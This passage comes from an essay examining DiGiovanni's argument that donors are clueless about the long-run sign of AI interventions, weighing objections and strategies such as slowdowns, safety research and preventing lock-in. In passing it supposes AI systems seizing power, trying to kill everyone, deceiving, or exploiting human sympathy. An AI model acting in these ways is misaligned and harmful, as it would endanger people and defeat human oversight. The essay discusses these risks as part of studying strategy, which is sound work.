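Both sets of values lie within DiGiovanni's ranges and respect the order the donor is sure of. The total is negative whenever the gap between the rogue and malevolent futures is more than ten times the gap between the benevolent and rogue ones. So besides knowing which futures are better, the donor needs to know roughly how much better they are, or to find an intervention that gives almost nothing to malevolent humans.

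### When a positive sign is not enough

DiGiovanni points out that an intervention with a positive sign needn't be better than one without a determinate sign. Suppose a small research grant is worth +1 under every function, while the expected value of the foundation's campaign to slow AI ranges from −20 to +40. Only the grant is better than doing nothing. But the campaign is better than the grant under some functions and worse under others, so the two are incomparable, and the foundation has no impartial reason to choose the grant over the campaign.

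The grant's sign also depends on what other people would have done. Suppose it pays for staff who would otherwise have run the campaign for another organization. Under the function that makes the campaign worth +40, the grant adds 1 and prevents a gain of 40, for a total of −39. Under the function that makes the campaign worth −20, it adds 1 and prevents a loss of 20, for a total of +21. The grant no longer has a determinate sign, even though the research is as good as before and the only harm it does is to stop a campaign that also had no determinate sign.

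## Whether a best guess is enough to settle the sign

A board that can't tell whether a campaign would do more good than harm still has to vote, and most people would advise it to go with its best guess. Most of the published objections to DiGiovanni's argument defend some version of that advice. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, held a week of essays on the argument in August, *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). On September 1, DiGiovanni posted a list of claims that critics had wrongly attributed to him.

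### Putting a single number on it

The shortest objection is that no two options are ever incomparable, because people always have to choose something. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, imagines someone holding a gun to your temple and demanding that you name an exact minute. He writes that "you'd best pick the minute as well as you can", however silly the demand. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't show whether you have an impartial reason to choose one option over the other.

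A board member can check which position she is in by asking what would change her vote. If her best guess is that the campaign has a 0.55 chance of helping, then it is worth +10 to her. She should switch to doing nothing if that option comes with a bonus worth +11, but not if the bonus is worth only +9. Few of the people who could cast the vote could defend that cutoff.

Some philosophers think she must have a cutoff anyway, because rational belief always consists of a single probability function. Adam Elga draws this conclusion from puzzles like his pair of bets. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, adds that people's failure to reason like ideal Bayesians, who give every possibility an exact probability, doesn't count against the ideal. DiGiovanni answers that a standard of rationality has to fit people's situation. An impartial donor's values apply to fully detailed outcomes,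 and she can't describe any of those, so an exact expected value isn't well defined for her. He also doubts that an ideal reasoner would always have exact values.

Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, thinks this treats two questions as one: how to arrive at a number, and which number the evidence supports. The second may have an exact answer even if nobody can describe a method for finding it. That could be true, but it doesn't help the board much. If the evidence supports exactly 0.48, the campaign is worth −4, and if it supports 0.52, the campaign is worth +4. The campaign's value would have a sign, but the board still wouldn't know which. Chappell advises using your best judgment and holding the result tentatively, so the dispute is about how good that judgment is.

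DiGiovanni doesn't have a complete method either. In a question session, *AMA* (2026), he said that nobody has a full standard for setting probabilities, exact or imprecise. His own approach is to proceed as a precise Bayesian would and, wherever the choice among many probability functions seems arbitrary, to keep them all. Two careful people could follow this procedure and end up with representors of very different widths. His September list narrows the meaning of "arbitrary" a little. A comparison is arbitrary if, on balance, the person has no more justification for that verdict than for another. Lacking a formal justification doesn't by itself make it arbitrary.

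A more practical objection is that using exact numbers leads to better results. Lewis thinks that people like us decide better when we settle on a number and maximize expected value. The researcher Carl Shulman rejects imprecise beliefs because "coarsening credences leads to worse decisions and predictions". They have a point about predictions, because a forecaster who says 63% gives more information than one who says "somewhere between 40% and 80%", and anyone can check forecasters' scores once the questions resolve.

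Decisions are harder to score. DiGiovanni argues that the objection is circular when spelled out. To say that one procedure does better on average, you have to choose which decision problems to average over and how much each one counts, and those weights are themselves a precise probability distribution. *The Learning Trap* (2026), an entry in the essay contest, tries to avoid this circularity by simulating both kinds of agent and comparing how they do. But whoever designs such a simulation has to decide how often each kind of world comes up and how long the agents have to benefit from what they learn, and an altruist trying to affect the next thousand years doesn't know either of these things.

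### Money pumps

Someone who finds many options incomparable might also lose money through a series of trades that each look acceptable. Suppose the donor holds an agreement to fund the campaign with a dollar added. A trader offers to swap it for an agreement to do nothing. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers to swap that for the campaign without the dollar, and again she may accept. She ends up with something worse than what she started with under every function in her representor. If he sells her back the dollar version at a fair price, he can repeat the trades.

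Economists call this a *money pump*, and in 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used money pumps to argue that rational preferences are complete, meaning that they rank every pair of options. The donor can easily defend herself by refusing the second trade, because she remembers giving up something better. Gustafsson rules out that defense by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead and never on those already given up. DiGiovanni finds this principle much less plausible than his own normative premise. The principle has some appeal, since people usually tell each other to ignore sunk costs. But a donor who can avoid the loss by remembering her past trades has no urgent reason to invent a probability.

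Even a successful money pump argument wouldn't support the campaign. It could show at most that the donor should settle on some ranking, because the trader can't exploit a donor who is sure the campaign is worth +10 or one who is sure it is worth −10.

### A coin flip that makes trouble for incomparability

Other objections concern *deference*, the idea that your preferences now should match those you would have if you knew more. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) construct a case in which incomparability leads to a contradiction. It involves two possible lives, an artist's and a banker's. Neither is better, and they aren't equally good, because a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. A fair coin decides which lives two people get.

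| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person is an artist, second is a banker | First person is a banker, second is an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both have the improved artist's life | Both are bankers |

Lottery 1 gives each person a 50% chance of the artist's life and a 50% chance of the banker's. Lottery 2 gives them the same odds, but the artist's life is improved. Lottery 2 is therefore the better prospect for both people, which seems to make it better overall.

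Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two improved artists or two bankers. Changing one person's life from banker to artist makes the outcome incomparable with the original, and the slight improvement is too small to change that. So no possible outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any possible outcome of Lottery 1. It seems to follow that Lottery 2 is *not* better overall.

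Tarsney and colleagues call the second inference Negative Dominance. Both inferences look safe, so they conclude that the mistake may be treating the two lives as incomparable. They think the most natural way for people who believe in incomparability to avoid the problem is to give up that belief.

A donor who uses maximality has already given it up. Let the artist's life be worth *x*, the banker's *y* and the improvement 1, and let *x* and *y* take different values under different functions. Then:

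> Lottery 1: *x* + *y*, however the coin lands
>
> Lottery 2: ½ × 2(*x* + 1) + ½ × 2*y* = *x* + *y* + 1

Lottery 2 is worth 1 more under every function, so maximality ranks it higher and avoids the contradiction, even though none of the individual results are comparable.

The lives in this example are incomparable because of how people value them, but the same thing happens when options are incomparable because the donor's beliefs are imprecise, as with the campaign and doing nothing. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two sealed envelopes contains the instruction "fund the campaign" and which contains "do nothing", and someone adds a dollar to the second envelope. If *q* is the campaign's chance of helping, the first envelope is worth 100*q* − 50, which is between −10 and +20 for the donor, whose *q* runs from 0.4 to 0.7. The second is always worth exactly 1 more, so she should take it.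 But she knows that once she sees what is inside, she will have no preference between the two, whichever way the coin landed.

Hare thinks that people in such cases should take the sweetened option and stop deferring to their better-informed selves. Chappell uses this against the normative premise, which asks the donor what an idealized version of herself would conclude. A commenter on Chappell's essay objects that an idealized self reasons better but has the same evidence, so she doesn't know how the coin landed. She would do the calculation above and take the second envelope too. In his September list, DiGiovanni adds that his argument doesn't strictly depend on deferring to an idealized self. In the contest, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) pointed out that a donor could learn a better-informed person's verdict without learning the reasons for it, which would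 help if such a person existed and had looked at the campaign.

The dollar settles the choice of envelope only because the coin makes the two envelopes otherwise equal, and nothing comparable makes running a campaign and not running one otherwise equal. DiGiovanni makes the related point that deference principles and money pumps provide no information about an action's expected consequences. They can show that a set of preferences is odd, but a donor can't use them to work out what a slowdown would do.

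### Doing slightly better than chance

Lewis offers evidence that human judgment contains some information about consequences. People with good forecasting records can answer a hard question about a war or an election after a few seconds' thought and still comfortably beat chance. He thinks similar judgment should give "better than nothing" guesses about which actions tend to be better.

If he is right, a tiny advantage could be enough for the donor to act on, even if she doesn't understand the far future. If the campaign is worth +100 when her guess is right and −100 when it is wrong, a 51% chance of being right gives it an expected value of +2.

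The calculation assumes that the forecaster's right guesses gain as much as her wrong guesses lose. If she is right 55% of the time and gains 100 when right but loses 130 when wrong, the expected value of acting on her guess is 55 − 58.5 = −3.5. Her record shows how often she is right about questions that resolve, but not how bad her mistakes are when she misses something about a technology nobody has built yet.

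The donor also needs a reason to think that her guess has a 51% chance of being right. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting research is weak evidence in favor of our intuitions, but he thinks the problem of biased sampling counts against that evidence, and he finds it unclear how to weigh the two. If the donor says that her intuition can weigh them, he asks how she knows that this intuition beats chance. Her representor might then include chances of being right from 48% to 55%, which makes the guess worth between −4 and +10.

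West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, gives a more hopeful account of what happens when someone discovers a new argument. Often she already had the relevant facts but hadn't put them together, so her estimates are the running results of an unfinished calculation. On this account it makes sense to use the latest result, just as you might use a partial vote count. But this works only if the votes counted so far resemble the rest, and they won't if the rural districts always report first.

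This objection could gain the most from further evidence. DiGiovanni himself suggests studying forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered surprising considerations at different rates, to see which methods stay accurate as surprises become more common. For now, Lewis's evidence comes from questions very different from the foundation's, and DiGiovanni's plausible source of bias hasn't been measured. The donor can reasonably trust good forecasters on whether reckless companies would catch up during a two-year slowdown, but she has much less reason to trust them on whether the slowdown is good for everyone who will ever live.

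### Comparisons that seem obvious

Chappell thinks the conclusion is less believable than the premises. He argues that we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to make the world worse, so any argument that implies we can't has a false premise. If a reader gives each of DiGiovanni's three premises an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%, so she can doubt the conclusion without first finding the faulty premise.

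DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences. Judging this requires adding up the consequences, and there are too many of them, and they are too strange, for anyone to trust an immediate impression of the total. In September he clarified that he objects only to intuitions about the total, not to intuitions in general.

In the comments on Richard Chappell's essay, a critic imagines "Anti-Richard", who agrees with Chappell about which questions matter but judges that nuclear war would be good overall, because the survivors might become more peaceful and harder to wipe out, or humanity might disappear and leave the galaxy to kinder aliens. The critic asks why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answers that people can ask the same question about anything, including whether the past is a guide to the future, and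 that at some point you have to judge which claims are more credible.

The critic's response is hard to dismiss. Evolution has corrected our beliefs about cliffs, because people who thought it was safe to jump off them died, but nothing has ever corrected anyone's beliefs about the total effect of a nuclear war on all future beings. We would also find nuclear war just as horrifying if we cared only about the people it would kill in the first month. Our horror is therefore poor evidence about the war's effects over the rest of time, though it is a very good reason not to start one.

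Chappell also appeals to what he calls *value correlation*, the principle that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to turn out well in the long run, although there are many exceptions. He considers this common sense, much like expecting the future to resemble the past. The principle would give bed nets a positive sign. If anything, it counts against the foundation's campaign for a slowdown, whose earliest visible effect may be to delay medicines that sick people are waiting for. The campaign's supporters would have to answer with arguments about the long run.

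Chappell replies to Lenman that unknown effects are no reason against saving a child. This reply doesn't cover cases where the evidence points in several directions and we don't know how to weigh it. Chappell admits that these cases are harder, and he offers no formula for the weighing, which he calls a judgment call. The campaign to slow AI is one of these cases.

### Coarse models in everyday life

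Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people are always in the position DiGiovanni describes. Someone choosing a school for her daughter can't list the possible outcomes, has no exact probabilities and will certainly overlook something important. If that doesn't leave her clueless about schools, he sees no reason it should leave a donor clueless about the impartial good.

In his September list, DiGiovanni agrees that the two decisions have the same defects and differ only in degree. On his account, a person can trust her judgment if she understands the mechanisms involved or if similar judgments have worked well before. The mother knows roughly how schools affect children, and she can ask parents whose children have finished school. The donor has no comparable knowledge about a civilization run by superintelligent machines and can't ask anyone who has experienced one.

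In the question session, a reader asked what would happen if researchers had a good theory of movements that try to shape new technologies. DiGiovanni suspected that they would still be clueless about building an AI safety movement. Even a theory that predicted accurately over several years might fail over longer periods, and a theory detailed enough to cover everything that matters might be impossible to use. He allowed that sufficiently advanced AI might overcome these problems.

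The historical evidence is open to dispute too. DiGiovanni thinks altruists keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions, and infers that they will discover more. His clearest example is persuading people to eat less beef. This seems to help animals, but many of those people will eat chicken or fish instead. A cow provides far more meat than a chicken, so more animals suffer.

A participant in the session remembered discussing this problem at one of his first effective altruism conferences, and being told in 2015 that drawing attention to dangerous AI could do more harm than good. In his experience, the movement had recently refined old considerations and found few new ones. DiGiovanni replied that people had been only vaguely aware of these risks, and had underrated them because they couldn't see how the harm would come about. His reply fits the beef example fairly well.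 But if he counts every underestimated risk as a failure of awareness, then ordinary forecasting errors also count as evidence for his conclusion, and the record of such failures looks worse than it is.

### From a certain catastrophe to a real grant

The last two objections both raise the question of where sound comparisons end. Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* approaches it through a short story about a train journey. The journey starts with cases in which the right choice is clear, and the choice becomes a little more realistic at each station. Passengers should get off before Arbitraryland, where people hold opinions about the impartial good that are no better justified than the opposite opinions.

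At the first station there is a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and the passenger has to decide whether to press it. Passengers who aren't sure that extinction is bad get off before the train leaves, and for the rest the comparison is easy. A commenter objects that it is easy only because the description of the button already includes its consequences. If the button were only labelled "guaranteed catastrophe", and the label might be wrong, the passenger would have to work out what pressing it does. The example therefore shows that impartial comparisons are possible in principle, which DiGiovanni accepts, but not that anyone can make one about an action whose results they have to predict.

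At the second station, a superintelligent AI is trying to kill everyone, and the passenger can stop it. If the passenger doesn't, it will very probably succeed, but it could fail, and the survivors might be much more careful afterwards. Buhler compares stopping the attack to putting out every small forest fire, which lets dead wood build up and makes later fires worse. At the following stations, the attackers are the world's best bioengineers, then the leaders of all the nuclear states, then a single president. Each is less likely to succeed than the one before, so the chance that people survive and learn from the attack matters more.

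Some arithmetic shows how quickly this changes the comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the attack succeeds, and let *r* be the probability that humanity dies out later if there is no attack. Suppose that surviving an attack would reduce this later risk by *d*. Stopping the attack leaves a total risk of *r*. Letting it happen leaves *p* + (1 − *p*)(*r* − *d*). Stopping it therefore reduces the risk of extinction only if:

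> *d* < *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *p*)

With a later risk of 20%, the results are:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Stopping it raises the risk of extinction if survival would cut the later risk by |
|---|---|
| 90% | No possible amount |
| 10% | More than 8.9 percentage points |
| 1% | More than 0.8 percentage points |
| 0.1% | More than 0.08 percentage points |

If the attack is more likely to succeed than humanity is to die out anyway, stopping it is better no matter what the survivors would learn, and a passenger can be confident of this without knowing anything else about the future. If the attack has only a 1% chance of success, she has to know whether a nuclear war would reduce later risks by at least 0.8 percentage points. It might reduce them by ten points, or increase them by ten because the survivors were poor, frightened and heavily armed. An impartial comparison based on extinction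 stops being sound at about this point, before the passenger has reached a choice that anyone actually faces.

Later stations add doubts about whether the action works as intended. At one, the action is persuading the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Tony, the passenger's companion, worries that rival countries might see this as preparation for an attack, and that it might take attention away from AI. At another, the action is persuading the government to take the risk of nuclear extinction more seriously, which could also make it quicker to retaliate. Tony thinks this may be the first station with a real choice, and the passenger always gets off well before it. Building up the AI safety community is the last stop on her list, after several stations she knows nothing about.

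Tony admits that she can't say exactly where the border is. This somewhat strengthens Ngo's objection, because someone who can't locate a border should hesitate to say that every real decision lies beyond it. But blurred borders are common, and people can tell day from night without agreeing on when dusk begins. DiGiovanni says that an argument about a specific pair of actions could defeat his claim, but that the burden of proof is high.

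The arithmetic suggests where to look for such a pair. If a company's own tests showed that a system would probably seize power, and the company were about to switch it on anyway, preventing the launch would be a real decision close to the second station. The donor would still need reasons to think that a takeover is worse than the alternatives, and that no similar system would follow a month later. The foundation's campaign is much further down the line, because it has to persuade a government, change what several companies do and avoid helping the most reckless of them, all before anyone knows which systems are dangerous.

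## AI strategies proposed as robust, tested one by one

Few people who work on AI believe that their own project is in Arbitraryland. They usually expect it to turn out well even if they have overlooked a lot. Their reason is often a general principle, for example that unknown effects cancel out or that simple arguments are safer than complicated ones. DiGiovanni reviews six such principles and thinks that none of them justifies ranking one strategy above another. Supporters of almost any strategy could appeal to almost any of the six, but each principle is easiest to judge alongside the strategy that depends on it most.

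### Technical safety research

Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to work out in advance how the systems could go wrong. In an online debate about whether this might backfire, one researcher argued that planning only has to be better than not planning, and gave an analogy. Two equally skilled teams each get an hour with the rulebook of a complicated new board game. One team studies it and makes plans, while the other throws it away and watches television. Neither team has played the game, so the first team's plans may be full of wishful thinking, but most people would still bet on that team.

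The researcher also gave a specific example, a study of what a powerful AI system would do if a cosmic ray flipped one bit in its memory. It is hard to see whom the study could hurt. Anything might eventually follow from it, but that uncertainty alone is no reason not to do it. This reasoning assumes that unknown effects cancel out, as they seem to when someone helps an old lady across the road.

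The other side in the debate pointed to specific harms. Research that teaches AI systems human values in detail may give them values that are almost right, which could be worse than values that are far off. A system that understands suffering well, but has a minus sign where its programmers meant a plus, might cause as much suffering as it can, while a system that knows nothing about suffering has no particular reason to cause it. Programmers have already made a sign error of this kind with GPT-2, an early language model. And if an AI system cares about people, rival systems could threaten those people to influence it. Another problem is that anyone can use published safety research, whereas in the board game only the team that reads the rulebook benefits from it. A method that makes a system more obedient also makes it easier to sell, which may bring in money to build a stronger one.

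Suppose the donor values the direct benefit of some research at +5 and the unknown effects at 0. She then hears about near misses, which suggest that the unknown effects are between 1 and 12 points worse than she assumed. She has probably missed some benefits too, which would make the unknown effects between 1 and 12 points better. Her total now runs from −6 to +16. To go back to +5, she would have to assume that the two adjustments balance exactly, which DiGiovanni calls artificial precision.

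The researcher eventually suggested that they had been talking about different kinds of work. Some publications do good on some plausible views and no harm on any, while others do good on some views and harm on others. The researcher thought that most technical work was harmless, but that proposals about AI policy often weren't. The skeptic thought that, for nearly all technical work, reasonable people could disagree about whether it does more good than harm. The cosmic ray study comes about as close to passing the robustness test as any project could. The case for the study doesn't extend to the whole field, because a funder who supports the field also pays for the work on human values and for the methods that companies will use to sell their products.

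### Slowing or pausing development

The value of a slowdown depends on what people do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and they have begun to speed up the development of their successors. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

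In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to slow AI development. One comment published with the statement warns that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

A slowdown could make things worse by giving the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a purely American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Suppose the lead is nine months and American companies lose twelve. Chinese companies would end up three months ahead if they lost no time, but would still be one month behind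 if they lost four months. Whether a slowdown gives up the lead therefore depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress, which researchers can at least study.

People have argued about slowdowns for years, and the foundation's board could list every consideration they have raised, weigh them and trust the result. This requires treating the known considerations as a fair sample of all considerations. Supporters of this principle say that nobody knows which way the sample is biased, so the best estimate of the bias is zero. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of a bias is not a reason to think there isn't one. A pollster who suspects that her sample leans one way or the other, but can't tell which, shouldn't publish the result as if the sample were balanced.

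In late 2026, the board could have tested part of its list against a real case. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. In pretraining, a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

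The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected the delay to achieve much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Going by the model's median, someone who expected a six-week postponement would have overestimated the effect by a factor of 14 to 21.

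Other measures slow the research itself. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, considered a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make their models more capable.

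| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself (Larsen and Dean) |

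A wait can cause a total delay longer than the wait itself because it applies again to each new model. The estimates are uncertain and all come from one group or from people using its model, so they don't confirm one another. They all point in the same direction, though, and suggest that a measure's effect depends mostly on whether it slows research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly small. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who wants to slow from 90 km/h to 50. He now thinks the proposal is closer to slowing to 85, and that the driver should stop the car.

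Amodei's September essay also drew a lawsuit that he didn't want. Six days after he published it, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers' evidence includes the essay, the approving replies that the other companies' leaders posted the same day and the employees' statement from July. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. If the suit makes companies afraid to discuss a joint slowdown, Amodei's call for one will have made it harder to achieve. The suit could also push the government to say which discussions are legal, which would make a joint slowdown easier.

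Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, so the lawsuit isn't a case of unawareness. The board could also have listed this risk and perhaps estimated its size. The near-term effects of a slowdown can often be studied this way, even if the first guesses are far off.

The board still wouldn't know whether it is better for powerful AI to arrive later. Amodei opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would have to wait for its benefits. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. They could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether a five-year pause would be good or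 bad. A pause that long would also change which governments, companies and ideas are dominant when superintelligence arrives, and neither of them can say whether that change would be better or worse for everyone who comes later.

### Raising awareness and building a movement

The essayist Brian Tomasik asks what an effective altruist could have done in 1800. Such a person couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that help people cooperate were important. Promoting them may have been close to the best thing to do then, and Tomasik suggests they may still be among the best options today. A movement that gets people to think carefully about AI could make a similar case, on the principle that what worked for people in the past, who were also unaware of a great deal, will work again.

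DiGiovanni accepts this as evidence but considers it weak. We can explain why peace and reflection would have helped people over the two centuries after 1815. Despite many surprises, human welfare still depended mainly on economics, politics and human biology, which work in fairly familiar ways. But the value of the far future may depend on how superintelligent machines settle space, and peace in 1815 is poor evidence about that.

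Whether the altruist succeeded also depends on whose welfare we count. Peace and stable institutions helped make factory farming possible, so someone who counts farmed animals might judge the same two centuries a disaster. Someone in 1800 who cared most about saving souls would judge that modern philosophy had done enormous harm. Tomasik's example works best for people who cared mostly about human welfare over a few generations.

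Weak evidence, like the dollar added to the slowdown campaign, does not settle the board's decision unless it raises the whole range of expected values above zero.

### Whether early warnings helped start the race

Early warnings about AI are the most awkward example for Tomasik's principle. Those who gave them wanted others to be careful, but some listeners went on to build AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that nobody had done more to accelerate general AI than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn that it could kill everyone. Altman credited him with getting many people interested, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

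Anthropic is another example. Amodei says that his views about AI's risks led to its founding. He wanted to build AI carefully and make other companies compete on safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. He also admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic pushes its competitors to race both on safety and to develop AI faster. He thinks the safety gains aren't worth the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

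These examples show that the warnings contributed to the race. To show that they did more harm than good, a critic would have to know how AI would have developed without them. Chips were getting faster anyway, and other people might have built the same systems a few years later with nobody around them worrying about safety. The employees' statement and Anthropic's delay also resulted partly from the warnings.

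Early awareness-raising about AI, like persuading people to eat less beef, is one of DiGiovanni's examples of an action that seemed good but whose overall effect turned out to be doubtful or negative. In the question session, *AMA*, a participant asked him for his clearest example of such a reversal. By the participant's strict standard, people's estimates of the action's value should have been narrow and on one side of zero before they learned of the new consideration, and narrow and on the other side afterwards. The participant doubted that the AI warnings met this standard, and guessed that most people involved had always had estimates that comfortably included zero. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants for the foundation Open Philanthropy, has similarly said that whenever he looked into the long-term case for an AI intervention, he found the intervention nearly as likely to do harm as good.

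If the participant is right, the warnings are a weak example of a reversal, because nobody had been confident about their effect in the first place. But this doesn't support the claim that awareness-raising is robust, since it suggests that people already doubted whether the work would do more good than harm when it began. Defenders of the claim could reply that an estimate can include zero and still be robust to arbitrary choices, but nobody in the exchange tried to show that this estimate was.

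Other readers pointed out that effective altruism is a young movement, so its lack of clear reversals is weak evidence of how often they happen over centuries. Its few apparent reversals are weak evidence for the same reason. A donor has some reason to expect surprises based on this record, but nobody has collected the cases systematically or counted how often first impressions turned out to be right.

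Ngo has written about how the AI safety movement backfired, but he thinks that what it learns from its mistakes may well matter more than the harm they did. He compares the movement to an organism in its adolescence. DiGiovanni replies that "may well" doesn't establish much, since the largest effects might instead come from the damage already done, or from decisions people make soon, while they still understand very little.

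### Preventing irreversible outcomes

Most effects fade with time. A law with a 1% chance of repeal each year lasts a hundred years on average. But if an AI system took permanent control of the world, or humanity died out, the result would last indefinitely. People who want to help the far future therefore look for events that could make an outcome permanent, known as *lock-in*, and try to prevent the bad ones. They argue that these events may be only a few years away, so they should be easier to predict than most of what determines the far future. DiGiovanni considers this one of the strongest approaches he rejects.

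Permanence makes mistakes larger as well, so it can't determine an intervention's sign any more than the number of future people can.

Preventing one kind of lock-in can also make another more likely. Suppose a government speeds up its country's AI companies so that no dictatorship can use AI to make its rule permanent. This lowers the probability of permanent dictatorship by two percentage points but raises the probability of an AI takeover by one point, because the companies have less time for safety. The policy is good only if permanent dictatorship is more than half as bad as a takeover. If the probability of a takeover rises by three points instead, dictatorship has to be more than one and a half times as bad. So the government has to compare two disasters that it can describe only in outline and know how much its policy affects the probability of each.

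An event can be close in time and still be unfamiliar. Nobody has ever shaped the goals of a superintelligent machine, and forecasters needed a detailed model just to estimate the effect of a six-week delay at one company. Besides implementation robustness, DiGiovanni wants some reason to believe that an attempt would fail gracefully. A treaty that put every advanced chip under one international agency might prevent a reckless race, but if it failed, it might do so by giving a tyrant a single agency to take over.

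Some people treat preventing lock-in as a wager. If the future is predictable enough, their work does enormous good, and if the future is too chaotic, nothing anyone does matters, so they may as well try. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the donor understands the situation, in which case her work is worth +20. If it is worth exactly 0 otherwise, its overall expected value is +2 and the wager succeeds. But if she doesn't understand the situation, her work might also help lock in something worse. If its expected value in that case is anywhere between −10 and +10, the overall expected value is between −7 and +11.

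The case for the strategy is strongest when the irreversible event is very close and very likely, as it is near the second station of Buhler's train journey. Most work on lock-in happens years earlier, when people are still drafting treaties and choosing which companies to help.

### Advocating for the welfare of AI systems

The case for protecting AI systems is that some of them may be able to suffer, and companies could run billions of copies of them. It would be good if people cared about this before laws and habits become hard to change. Supporters can admit that they know little about the future and still say that their argument doesn't depend on the details of how it goes.

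They rely on the principle that simpler arguments are more likely to be right. If each step of an argument has an 80% chance of being right, a two-step argument has a 64% chance of being entirely right, and a ten-step argument only about 11%. On this principle, long chains of speculation about side effects should count for very little.

DiGiovanni agrees that any particular complicated effect is less likely to be real, but denies that complicated effects are unimportant taken together, because there are so many of them. Suppose each extra step halves the chance that an effect is real, but each effect could lead to three more. Then for one single-step effect with a probability of ½, there are 81 possible five-step effects, each with a probability of 1/32. On average, about 2.5 of those 81 will be real. They might cancel out, but assuming this relies again on the principle about unknown effects.

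The objection that hostile AI systems could exploit people's sympathy is also simple, with about as many steps as the argument for advocacy, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either one.

One contestant in the essay competition defends simple arguments in another way. He suggests that before looking at any evidence, we should assume that the choice between two actions makes only a small difference, about as large as the range of welfare in a single life. Weak evidence then barely changes our estimates, however large the effects it suggests. To see how this works, suppose that the starting assumption and the errors both follow bell curves. If *s* is the spread of the differences we expect and *e* is the typical error of an estimate, then:

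> adjusted estimate = original estimate × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Let *s* be 1. If a donation for malaria nets is estimated at +2 from good studies, with a typical error of 0.5, the adjusted estimate is +1.6. If AI advocacy is estimated at +1,000 from a speculative argument, with a typical error of 1,000, the adjusted estimate is about +0.001.

The contestant thinks people may be free to choose this starting assumption, because evidence can't determine where they should start. An impartial donor who expects trillions of future people will find it hard to accept, since it nearly rules out in advance that her actions could affect many of them. The assumption also makes AI advocacy worth so little that an hour of the donor's time might outweigh it, though the malaria nets still do more good than harm.

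### Saving resources and doing research for later

People who can't tell which interventions are good might save money, train researchers and study the problem, so that better-informed successors can judge and act. This strategy assumes that capacity is always useful. Muehlhauser's doubts about AI interventions led him to focus almost entirely on building such capacity.

DiGiovanni divides these strategies by how much they change the world in the meantime. Building a movement, spreading values and gaining influence over AI companies all have a high footprint, meaning they change it a lot. They are supposed to give more power to people who share the donor's values, but increasing one form of power can reduce another. These forms include access to advanced AI, influence over governments, bargaining strength and protection from catastrophe. For example, a program that trains safety researchers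 may give its graduates influence inside AI companies but also help those companies build stronger systems sooner.

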